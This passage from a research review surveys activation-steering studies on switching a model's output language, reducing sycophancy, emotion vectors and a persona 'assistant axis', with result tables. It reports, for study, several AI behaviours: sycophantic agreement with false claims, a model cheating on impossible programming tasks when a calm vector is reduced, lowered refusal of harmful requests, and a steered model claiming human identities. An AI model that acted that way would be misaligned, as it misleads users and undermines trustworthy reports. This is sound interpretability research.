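A fluent switch of language can still change what the model says. Srivastav gave Qwen 3.5-2B a Chinese sentence about the Swedish Academy's attempts to reach Bob Dylan after he won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. The unsteered model replied in Chinese and confirmed that Dylan had won. With steering at layer 18 and α = 2, it replied in good English that Dylan "was never awarded" the prize. On average, the same setting switched the language almost completely, cutting the proportion of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.003. Such a small model might have made the same mistake if asked in English without steering, so the example does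 not prove that steering damaged its knowledge.

To measure changes in meaning more widely, Srivastav asked a language model to compare 800 pairs of steered and unsteered replies without knowing which was which. The most encouraging results came from 18 replies by Qwen 3.5-2B, steered from Chinese to English, all from settings where the language had switched without heavy repetition. These replies averaged 3.22 out of 4 for preserved meaning. Thirteen (72%) kept the facts of the original and two contradicted it, but with a sample this small, the true proportion that keep the facts could plausibly be anywhere between about 50% and 87%. In the wider set of pairs, strong or badly placed edits often changed the meaning along with the language.

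Srivastav also gave Qwen 3.5-2B 200 questions from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, and compared steering from English to Chinese with a plain instruction to use Chinese:

| Condition | Replies with reasoning in Chinese | Replies with a valid answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Prompted to use Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Steered moderately | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
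| Steered strongly | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Performance fell by 11.5 percentage points with moderate steering, but it also fell by 6.5 points with prompting, which doesn't edit the activations. Some of the loss under steering therefore probably comes from the model working in Chinese, which it may do less well. The difference between prompting and moderate steering could be due to chance (p = 0.132).

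Much of the loss also came from the format of the replies. Under moderate steering, 174 replies contained a valid final answer, and 161 of those (92.5%) were correct, compared with 92.0% for the unsteered model. This suggests that the steered model could still do the science but often failed to state its answer in the required form. If so, the edit left the capability intact but damaged another behaviour, following instructions about format. A developer would still have to deal with that side effect.

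However, the 92.5% may overstate the steered model's accuracy, because the 26 invalid replies were not necessarily a random sample. Hard questions might lead to longer reasoning, which gives the model more chances to break the format. A fair comparison would score both models on the 174 questions that the steered model answered validly. The unsteered model got 16 of the 200 questions wrong. If all 16 were among the 26 excluded questions, it got the other 174 right, and steering lowered accuracy on those by 7.5 points. If none were, it scored 158 out of 174, or 90.8%, and steering did not lower accuracy.

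Under strong steering, no reply contained a valid answer, so the setting is useless in practice. The result does not show whether the model had lost its knowledge or only its ability to express it.

### Other language vectors and sparse features

A better vector can change the language of an answer with less damage to its content. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, wanted to stop models from answering in a language the user had not asked for. They made a vector for each language by averaging a model's activations over many sentences in that language and subtracting the average over all languages. Because the sentences were translations of one another, the subtraction should cancel their content and leave only what is specific to the language. To switch a model from one language to another, they added the vector for the new language and subtracted the vector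 for the old one.

On translated versions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, steering changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by at most 0.4 points in German, Spanish, Indonesian, Swahili and Chinese. This is much better than the result for Qwen 3.5-2B on ARC-Easy, but it was also an easier test of steering. The questions were already in the language that the vector favoured, so steering did not have to switch the language, and the model had to give only the letter of an answer, which left little text for steering to degrade.

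Sterz and colleagues also used open questions, again with the question and answer in the same language. Their vectors changed accuracy by −3.1 to +0.9 points in three models. Another method, LSI, which edits only the numbers in the activation that are most specific to a language, lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 11.6 points. Both methods targeted the same behaviour in the same models, so an unavoidable link between language and knowledge cannot explain most of LSI's damage.

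The results were more mixed when Sterz and colleagues asked a question in one language and requested an answer in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the proportion of lines in the requested language from 33.1% to 93.7%, but the proportion of correct answers only from 16.6% to 25.4%. They counted an answer as correct only if it was in the requested language, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. When the requested language was Swahili, accuracy fell from 22.2% to 13.1%, even though the proportion of Swahili lines nearly doubled. Adding a small trained correction to the vectors raised average accuracy to 40.6%, so the model still had at least some of the knowledge that was missing from its answers with the simple vectors.

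An experiment on Qwen 2.5 fits the idea of a shared middle region. Sterz and colleagues steered all but one layer, leaving out each layer in turn. Control of the language weakened most when they left out one of the first two layers or a late layer. Leaving out a middle layer mattered less, as one would expect if the middle layers mainly handle content.

Researchers have also looked for individual features that represent a language. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one with 16,384 features per layer in Gemma-2-9B. They looked for features whose activity differed most between English sentences and their translations, then changed a single feature at a single layer. At the best settings,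 the model continued English prompts in Chinese 97.8% of the time, in Japanese 93.8%, in Spanish 88.8% and in French 85.2%.

Chou and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the steered text was to the English prompt, using a separate model that places sentences from different languages in one space. The average similarity was 0.509 for Chinese, 0.458 for Spanish, 0.435 for Japanese and 0.395 for French. Two unsteered English continuations of the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.456. The French figure looks low partly because texts in the wrong language scored 0. Dividing it by the 85.2% success rate gives about 0.46 for the texts that were in French.

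These scores show that the text stayed on topic, but not that it still made sense. In the Spanish continuation of a prompt that began "Artificial intelligence is important because", artificial intelligence was described as the intelligence that human beings have and no other animal can have. The Spanish is correct and the subject is right, but this is a poor account of artificial intelligence.

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found language features without using translations. They listed the features that were active for every sentence in a language, then discarded those that were also active for random strings of tokens, since these respond to things like punctuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, usually fewer than five features per language remained. Deleting them made the model worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected other languages, except that deleting the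 English features had almost no effect even on English. Wong and colleagues suggest that information about English may be entangled with general concepts, which agrees with the evidence that models use English-like states to represent meaning.

They scored steering on translation by multiplying the proportion of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Across three models, their sparse-feature vectors averaged 21.8, barely better than 20.5 for difference-in-means vectors and well below 30.8 for a prompt that named the language. Prompting did worse than the sparse-feature vectors when the models had to read a long English passage and answer questions about it in another language. It averaged 10.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, against 19.4 for the vectors, because the prompted models nearly always answered in English. Isolating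 a few features thus shows clearly how a model represents languages, but does not yet control the output language much better than subtracting averages does.

### Setting the language and another behaviour together

A more direct test of independence is to steer the language and another behaviour at the same time. If the two are independent, each edit should work as well in combination as it does alone.

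Kang and colleagues added a vector for the language and a vector for short answers, each at the layer where it had worked best alone. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a slight overlap in late layers. The combination still usually did worse than asking for a short answer in the target language, and the results varied a lot between languages. Combining the language vector with one related to refusal worked better. Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine better the closer they are to perpendicular, but three behaviours are too few to establish this. The overlap between the language and short-answer vectors may also reflect how many tokens each language needs, rather than anything the behaviours share.

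Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. They tested all 126 combinations of nine languages and 14 behaviour directions, such as formal or informal and humorous or serious, in each of nine models. Their score was generally a harmonic mean of success at the language, success at the behaviour and the relevance of the answer. This mean is low if any of its parts is low, so a model can't score well by getting the language right and ignoring the behaviour.

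Adding both vectors at a constant strength scored 49.6 out of 100, compared with 72.4 for prompting. The same vectors averaged 74.8 when Gurgurov and colleagues used them one at a time. Some drop is inevitable because the combined score is a harmonic mean, which falls closer to the lower score in each pair. But taking harmonic means of the separate scores gives an estimate of roughly 73 for edits that do not interfere with each other. Most of the drop must therefore come from interference between the edits.

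The effect on knowledge was also more than additive. Gurgurov and colleagues measured average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests in two Llama models, which scored 70.7% without steering. They compared constant strengths with *gates*, small trained functions that set the strength of each edit from the current activation:

| Strength of the edit | One behaviour steered | Language and another behaviour steered |
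|---|---|---|
| Constant | 62.3% | 41.6% |
| Set by gates | 68.1% | 63.9% |

At constant strength, one edit lowered the score by 8.4 points and two lowered it by 29.1, far more than double. The directions had little overlap, so this is another case in which nearly perpendicular edits interact. The size of the combined edit may explain part of the extra drop. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to one about 1.4 times as long, which could be enough to turn mild damage into collapse.

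Much of this damage is avoidable. When Gurgurov and colleagues trained gates separately for each behaviour and then combined them, the gates scored 64.8, but gates trained together scored 82.5. Training changed only the strengths of the edits, not their directions. The directions for language and the other behaviours were therefore separate enough to use together, as long as the strengths were set jointly.

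The behaviour directions also came entirely from English text, yet they worked when the model answered in Japanese, Arabic or Polish. A formality direction from English text can evidently make an answer more formal in a language with quite different rules of politeness. One would expect this if a model represents formality at least partly independently of the language it writes in.

Steering can therefore change the language a model answers in while preserving much of the content, but only within a range of layers and strengths, and that range narrows when steering also targets another behaviour. The good results at moderate strengths support the idea that surface habits are separable. But such habits can't be assumed to be independent, because even in these experiments two edits that were fairly harmless alone did serious damage together.

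## Experiments on sycophancy

A model that agrees with a user that 18 − 12 is 6 is being accurate, but if it agrees in the same words that the answer is 5, it is being sycophantic. Steering against sycophancy therefore risks suppressing accurate agreement too. This kind of risk hardly arises when steering a model's language, because anyone can see whether a reply is in Chinese, while the words "I agree" don't show whether the agreement was honest. A vector that made a model disagree with everything would get a perfect score on a test that contained only false claims.

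The risk that reducing sycophancy will also reduce honest agreement depends on how models represent agreement. If a model has a single tendency to agree, which training has made too strong, any edit that weakens it would also reduce some honest agreement. If the model instead represents agreement that contradicts its knowledge differently from agreement that matches it, an edit could reduce only the sycophantic kind.

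### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours. *Sycophantic agreement* is repeating a user's false claim, and *genuine agreement* is repeating a true one. *Sycophantic praise* is flattering the user, as in "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right. The two kinds of agreement belong to a grid:

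| | Model's answer is correct | Model's answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions whose answers the model knew, because a model that agrees that 18 − 12 is 5 isn't being sycophantic if it would have made that mistake anyway. When asked a question neutrally, the model had to assign the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the most likely alternative (a gap of 1 in log-probability) and give that answer in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies. The questions covered arithmetic and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. The prompts for testing praise introduced the user as a professor, so that calling the user brilliant for doing a subtraction would clearly be flattery.

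The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at every layer, using the activation at the end of the reply. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers. The similarity began to fall around layer 10 and reached about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with each of the other two at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

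In Llama-3.3-70B, readings from early layers misclassified 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine but almost none as disagreement. Readings from late layers misclassified only 7%. The model thus appears to represent agreement much earlier than it represents whether that agreement is genuine.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models along each direction. They measured the result with a *selectivity ratio*, which they calculated separately for each layer:

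s = (change in the target behaviour) / max(1, largest change in another behaviour).

Both changes are in percentage points and ignore the sign. The minimum of 1 in the denominator stops a tiny cross-effect from producing an enormous ratio. They counted a layer as selective if the target changed by at least 3 points and the ratio was at least 3. The table gives averages over all layers:

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in target (points) | Largest change in another behaviour (points) | Selective layers |
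|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
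| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

In every row, steering a behaviour changed that behaviour more than it changed the others. The largest effect on another behaviour was in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where steering praise also changed one kind of agreement by nearly 8 points.

These figures are good evidence that praise is separable from agreement, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separable from each other. The unsteered models agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, because the questions were ones they could answer correctly. The researchers could therefore only steer sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. Both edits would look perfectly selective even if the model had a single tendency to agree and both vectors simply strengthened it. Adding the sycophantic agreement vector would raise sycophantic agreement from near zero, while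 genuine agreement, already at its maximum, could not rise. Subtracting the genuine agreement vector would lower genuine agreement, while sycophantic agreement could not fall.

A further check, *subspace removal*, addresses part of this problem. Vennemeyer and colleagues collected each behaviour's vectors from all nine of their datasets and projected the subspace they span out of the activations. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Removing the subspace for sycophantic agreement cut its detection to between 0.44 and 0.55. In later layers, removing the other behaviours' subspaces reduced it only slightly. Steering was also still selective when they removed the other two behaviours' subspaces from each vector and steered with what was left. The effect of the sycophantic agreement vector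 evidently doesn't depend on the part it shares with the genuine agreement vector. But this steering test had the same limits on how far each rate could move.

A harder test avoids those limits. It used questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and Vennemeyer and colleagues did not check whether the model knew the answers. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of 2,451 replies and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering changed these rates as follows:

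| Edit | Sycophantic agreement (points) | Genuine agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the sycophantic-agreement vector | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Add the sycophantic-agreement vector | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Subtract the genuine-agreement vector | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Add the genuine-agreement vector | +0.9 | +2.9 |

This is a double dissociation, since one edit mainly reduces sycophantic agreement and another mainly reduces genuine agreement. Genuine agreement could also have risen, since its own vector raised it by 2.9 points, but the sycophantic-agreement vector barely changed it. The effects are small, though. Even after the best edit, the model agreed with misinformation 45.3% of the time, and a change of 0.9 points is only about 22 replies. Genuine agreement also started much lower. Relative to their starting rates, subtracting the sycophantic-agreement vector reduced sycophantic agreement by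 9% and genuine agreement by 3%.

Results were mixed on SYCON-Bench, in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. The vector for sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 per conversation.

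### Testing a sycophancy vector on true statements

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion. It tested models on each topic in two conversations, with the user taking opposite sides. A model that agrees both times is probably going along with the user. On factual topics, one side is true, so the test also shows whether steering makes the model reject facts.

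Buchan built a vector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by subtracting the average activation before the model agreed from the average before it disagreed. The prompt told the model to act as a friend having a casual conversation. Without steering, the model agreed with whichever side the user took about 93% of the time on seven topics, most of them matters of taste such as cats versus dogs. It also agreed with about 96% of a comparable set of true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Steering cut agreement by 89% on the seven topics and by 14% on the comparable true statements. Across all the true statements about settled science, it cut agreement by 20%.

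The vector therefore wasn't specific to sycophancy, but it affected sycophantic agreement about six times as much as honest agreement. It would count as selective by the standard Vennemeyer and colleagues applied to layers, which was a ratio of at least 3. The two studies disagree partly because they use different standards. A ratio of 6 is respectable in an experiment, but few developers would accept an assistant that had become noticeably less willing to confirm that vaccines don't cause autism.

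The damage also depended on the prompt. Buchan replaced the casual conversation with a neutral question and halved the steering strength. Agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%, compared with a fall of 3% under the casual prompt. The neutral prompt had already reduced sycophantic agreement from 93% to 5% without steering, so the vector did the most harm where there was almost no sycophancy left to remove. In this model, changing the prompt reduced sycophancy much more selectively than steering.

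The harm was predictable. For each topic, Buchan took the lower of the two agreement rates, which is high only if the model agrees with both sides. This number correlated with the effect of steering at 0.88 across the original 25 topics and 0.84 across 12 new ones. A developer could measure it before building any vector.

Buchan also compared activations from sycophantic and factual agreement and found that they varied along largely different directions. The steering vector overlapped about equally with both. Buchan concludes that researchers could read the difference from the activations but could not use it to control the model. That conclusion may be too strong, because the sycophantic and factual examples also differed in subject. Activations about cats and coffee would probably differ from activations about vaccines and the Moon landing even if the model represented agreement identically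 in both.

### How the choice of contrast examples could explain the clash

Buchan's vector came from examples of agreement and disagreement, so it was bound to contain a general push towards disagreement, while Vennemeyer and colleagues had examples from all four cells of their grid. A simple model shows why this difference in examples could matter.

Suppose that each activation contains a component a for agreeing with the user and a component f for giving a false answer, and that either component changes sign in the opposite case:

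| Behaviour | Activation |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | a + f |
| Genuine agreement | a − f |
| Correct disagreement | −a − f |
| Incorrect disagreement | −a + f |

With equal numbers of examples in each cell, subtracting the average of the other three cells gives a vector proportional to a + f for sycophantic agreement and to a − f for genuine agreement. If a and f are perpendicular, the cosine between these vectors is

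(|a|² − |f|²) / (|a|² + |f|²).

The cosine is close to 1 when f is much shorter than a, as in the early layers of Qwen3-30B, and close to 0 when f and a are nearly equal in length, as at layer 25. The two vectors being compared can therefore be almost perpendicular even though both contain all of a, the tendency to agree.

Steering can still be selective in this model. Subtracting a + f pushes towards disagreement and towards the true answer. If the user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, both pushes favour answering 6. If the user correctly says 6, the push towards disagreement opposes that answer, the push towards truth favours it, and the two roughly cancel. Subtracting a alone provides no push towards truth, so it reduces honest agreement too.

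Buchan's examples could not have supplied f, because the matters of taste had no false answers and, on settled facts, the model almost never agreed with the false side. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it. Among other differences between the studies, Buchan steered at layer 8, and in Vennemeyer and colleagues' models the two kinds of agreement had barely begun to separate that early. The best test would be to apply both vectors to the same model, at several layers, with true and false claims.

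The same weakness affects standard sycophancy vectors. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) built its vectors from 450 questions in which a user states an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. Each pair of examples has one answer that matches the user's opinion and one that doesn't. These vectors could raise and lower sycophancy in all three models tested. But an opinion has no right answer in the way a sum does, so such examples contrast agreement with disagreement without also contrasting honesty with dishonesty.

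More finely graded examples would not alone separate sycophancy from agreement in general. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had a model rewrite each neutral reply three times to be progressively more sycophantic and three times to be progressively less so. They kept only sparse-autoencoder features whose activity rose steadily along this scale. Steering with those features made Llama 3.1 8B less sycophantic than comparable methods did. This filter should discard features that appear at only one level by accident, but a feature for general agreement would probably also rise steadily with sycophancy and pass the filter.

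### Facts and opinions

Sycophantic agreement may have separable parts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) distinguishes giving in about a fact from giving in about an opinion. In the test conversations, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or takes a neutral position, and the user pushes back, for example with "No, that's not true." The model then either gives in or holds its position.

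The researchers built one vector from the factual conversations and another from the conversations about opinions. They tested each vector on both kinds and measured how far it could move the rate of sycophancy:

| Model | Behaviour measured | Vector from the same kind | Vector from the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual sycophancy | 68 points | 64 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion sycophancy | 80 points | 82 points |
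| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual sycophancy | 22 points | 11 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion sycophancy | 59 points | 19 points |

The vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy were interchangeable in Gemma, where their cosine was 0.84. In Llama, their cosine was −0.11, and each kind of sycophancy changed two to three times as much when steered with its own vector as with the other. The steering results are stronger evidence of separation than the cosine, since unrelated vectors usually have a cosine near zero anyway. The separation in Llama is incomplete, however, because the factual vector changed opinion sycophancy by 19 points and factual sycophancy by 22.

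Probes showed the same pattern. A probe trained on factual sycophancy had an AUROC of 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Gemma, but 0.91 on facts and 0.61 on opinions in Llama. The probes may have relied partly on wording, however. A classifier given only the text of the replies scored between 0.84 and 0.97 on the four combinations of model and kind of sycophancy.

Separate vectors could be useful in a model like Llama. With one vector built from both kinds of example, Baez and colleagues lowered factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% at best without spoiling the replies. With two vectors whose strengths they set separately, they reached 9% and 7%. Some of the gain may come from trying more combinations of settings, since a wider search has more chances to find a low rate.

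Training can also move different kinds of sycophancy in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues tested Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, and again at the end of training. Between the two tests, its rate of abandoning correct answers under pressure fell by 5.2 points, but its rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose by 8.7 points. A single general level of sycophancy could not have produced both changes. In OLMo 3 7B, however, both rates rose over the same stages, by 7.4 and 13.9 points respectively.

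These results complicate the earlier finding that removing sycophancy about one subject, such as maths, often changes sycophancy about another. That study compared subjects, whereas Baez and colleagues compared claims that have a right answer with claims that don't. A model could easily separate facts from opinions without separating maths from science. Principal angles showed a shared axis across three social roles in Gemma-2-9B, but social role is a third way of dividing sycophancy, and evidence about one division doesn't settle the others.

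### Two small models without a usable direction

Some models may have no usable sycophancy direction. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then challenged the answers. The models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively. Qwen gave in more often when asked "Are you sure?" than when the user was upset, and the reverse was true of Llama.

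Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that would predict, just before the second answer, whether the model was about to give in. A pilot on Qwen gave an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.53 when they tested the direction on questions they had not used to build it. The pilot had only 52 examples in a space of 1,536 dimensions, where some direction will nearly always separate the examples by chance.

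With more data, the best results on unseen questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 minimum the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction. The same method perfectly detected whether a prompt contained a challenge, so the method itself worked. The researchers had also decided in advance to try steering only if a direction reached the minimum, so they ran no steering experiments.

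This failure doesn't contradict the positive results in larger models, for two reasons besides size. The study tested only one direction at one position in the prompt, and the models may represent giving in elsewhere or in a more complicated form. It also tried to predict the decision from activations read before the answer began. Vennemeyer and colleagues and Baez and colleagues had the easier task of recognising the decision at the end of the reply, when the text already showed what the model had done. Buchan did predict agreement before the reply, with an AUROC of 0.81 on new topics in an 8-billion-parameter model, but that was agreement of any kind, not specifically giving in.

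The pilot also gives reason for caution about other studies, because a direction that separates the examples used to build it may do so by chance, particularly when there are few of them.

### Vectors for sceptical roles

A vector can reduce sycophancy without being derived from examples of sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared existing vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) with a standard sycophancy vector, built by contrastive activation addition from about 2,000 pairs of answers. Each role vector was the difference between a model's activations when playing the role and when acting as its usual assistant. The test used philosophical questions on which the user had stated an opinion.

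The main measure was the log-probability of the answer that matched the user's opinion minus that of the alternative. On average, the role vectors reduced this difference 68% as much as the standard vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. However, the role vectors did relatively better in Gemma than in Qwen when measured by how often the models preferred the sycophantic answer. They lowered that rate by an average of 9.2 points in Gemma, against 8.9 for the standard vector, and by 13.0 points in Qwen, against 20.9. The Judge vector accounts for much of the gap in Qwen, because it changed the log-probabilities substantially but the rate by only 4.4 points.

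Part of the effect in Qwen did not depend on the vector's direction. Random vectors of the same length as the role vectors reduced the log-probability measure by about 40% as much as the role vectors did on average, and random vectors matched to the standard vector reduced it by 56% as much as that vector did. In Gemma, random vectors had much less effect.

The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the standard vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. This is another case in which nearly perpendicular vectors change the same behaviour, though they may still act through the same later layers.

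Kelkar and colleagues checked whether steering made Qwen contrary about facts by giving it eight true and eight false claims. Qwen answered all 16 correctly without steering and with the Skeptic, Judge or standard vector. With the Devil's Advocate vector, three replies were unclear. Eight true claims are too few to detect harm of the size Buchan found, because a model steered to reject 14% of true statements would still accept all eight about 30% of the time. Kelkar and colleagues did not test general capabilities.

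### Emotion, tone and refusal

Steering against sycophancy may also harm a model's tone. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters with each emotion, then recorded its activations as it read them back. These directions represent emotion concepts and affect behaviour, but they are not evidence that the model feels anything.

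*The Geometry of Yes*, an online post that describes and retests part of this work, reports that vectors for positive emotions such as happy, loving and calm were linked to sycophancy in Claude. Suppressing them made the model less sycophantic but harsher. Anthropic also reports that adding the calm vector made the model cheat less on impossible programming tasks, while reducing it made the model cheat more. A developer who subtracted calm to reduce flattery might therefore also make the model cheat more on programming tasks.

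Reducing sycophancy does not always make a model harsher. *The Geometry of Yes* describes experiments on Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B in which adding positive emotion made both models more sycophantic. Strongly subtracting it made Qwen harsher, but Gemma showed no harshness at any strength.

The post also tests whether positive emotion raises sycophancy because it overlaps with a wish for approval. A vector for approval-seeking and people-pleasing had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with positive emotion and raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen. After the researchers removed the part it shared with positive emotion, the vector no longer raised sycophancy, and the replies stayed warm. The post suggests that the remaining vector could reduce sycophancy without making a model cold. In Qwen, though, sycophancy only fell from around 20% to about 18%, which could easily be chance with 100 prompts.

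In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found one direction for how pleasant an emotion is and another for *arousal*, meaning how intense or calm it is. Steering Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B towards lower arousal reduced sycophancy but increased refusals. At the strongest setting, it raised the refusal rate from 20% to 86% on OKTest, a set of harmless requests that can look dangerous. Higher arousal increased sycophancy and cut refusals of harmful requests on another test from 87% to 5%. Steering along random directions had little effect on either behaviour.

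Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction works by changing the probability of particular words. Refusals depend on words such as "sorry" and "can't", compliance depends on words such as "sure", and the two groups differ in arousal. If so, the connection may be fairly superficial. The experiments show that a vector can control sycophancy smoothly and still be a poor choice, because it also changes a behaviour that matters more for safety. They don't show that every vector against sycophancy increases refusals.

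### Which parts separate, and in which models

| Behaviours compared | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Praise and agreement | Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-4B | Separate, with cross-effects of about 1.5 points or less |
| Praise and agreement | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mostly separate, but steering praise moves agreement by up to 8 points |
| Sycophantic and genuine agreement | Qwen3-30B | Separate on TruthfulQA, but the effects are small |
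| Sycophantic and genuine agreement | Llama-3-8B | Only partly separate with an agree-against-disagree vector |
| Factual and opinion sycophancy | Gemma-3-12B | Not separate |
| Factual and opinion sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | Partly separate |
| Sycophancy and a gentle tone | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 2.5-32B | Linked through positive emotion, though less clearly in Qwen |
| Sycophancy and a gentle tone | Gemma 3 27B | No harshness when positive emotion is reduced |

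Praise behaves more like a surface habit than any other part of sycophancy. A model can add a compliment to a reply or leave it out without changing the answer. Agreement depends on what the model knows, and a vector can reduce sycophantic agreement without also reducing honest agreement only if its effect depends on whether the user is right. This fits the proposed hierarchy, in which behaviours closer to a model's abilities are harder to change on their own. The differences between Gemma and Llama fit less well, because if all models shared the same hierarchy, factual and opinion sycophancy would be related in the same way in both.

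## Experiments on first-person speech and claims to have a mind

A chatbot that writes "I can help with that" uses the first person without claiming to be anyone in particular. If it writes "I'm Maria, a nurse from Leeds", it speaks as a character. If it writes "I feel lonely when you log off", it claims to have experiences. These habits can occur separately. A model can play a pirate without claiming real feelings, and it can claim feelings without using the word "I", as in "this system enjoys your company". An edit that changes one habit may therefore leave the others unchanged.

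### The word "I"

How often a model uses "I" is a poor guide to how often it claims to have feelings. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counts several human-like behaviours in chatbot conversations, including claims to have internal states. It reports first-person pronouns separately because they are so common that including them would obscure the results for the other behaviours.

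The most direct test of whether first-person speech is separable would be to stop a model from producing "I", "me" and "my" and then measure its capabilities. No such experiment seems to have been published. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists attempts to make text systems seem less human, some of which removed first-person pronouns or replaced them with "Language models". That work examined how such text affects people, for example whether "I" makes them trust a system more.

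A proper test of whether a model's abilities depend on first-person pronouns would block those words while the model is writing, because models often reason in sentences like "First I need to find the total". Removing the pronouns from a finished reply can't change what the model is able to do. The test would also need a control that blocks other words of similar frequency. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence about the word "I" is indirect.

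### Steering a model away from its usual character

Chat models have a default character, the helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents this character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations over the replies for each role. The *assistant axis*, a, is the difference-in-means direction from the average role to the default assistant.

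To see how steering affects self-description, the researchers used 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that the models normally play while still calling themselves AI. They asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, Qwen as a debugger gave its real name and described itself as a language model. When steered away from the assistant, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience in software, and as an economist it said it was born in São Paulo.

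All three models took on other identities more often when steered this way. Qwen was the most likely to describe itself as human. Gemma mostly took on nonhuman characters, and Llama was evenly split between human and nonhuman ones. Under very strong steering, Llama and Gemma began to speak in a mystical, theatrical style.

In the examples Lu and colleagues published, Qwen's responses contain "I" or "my" with and without steering, whatever identity they give. This suggests that a model's character can change without affecting its use of the first person. However, Lu and colleagues did not count pronouns, and nobody has shown that first-person use can be changed while the character stays the same.

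The axis also affects behaviour other than self-description. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a villainous role. The same steering also changed *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants. They became more likely to describe themselves as having a helpful job, such as therapist, and less likely to mention a religious or spiritual purpose. The axis therefore combines being an AI with being helpful, harmless and unspiritual. Some of that mixture may come from the choice of roles, which included prophets, ghosts and demons.

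Lu and colleagues tested capabilities only while keeping models close to the assistant. Their method, *activation capping*, sets a minimum reading τ along the axis. With a scaled to length 1, the edit is

h' = h − min(h·a − τ, 0)a.

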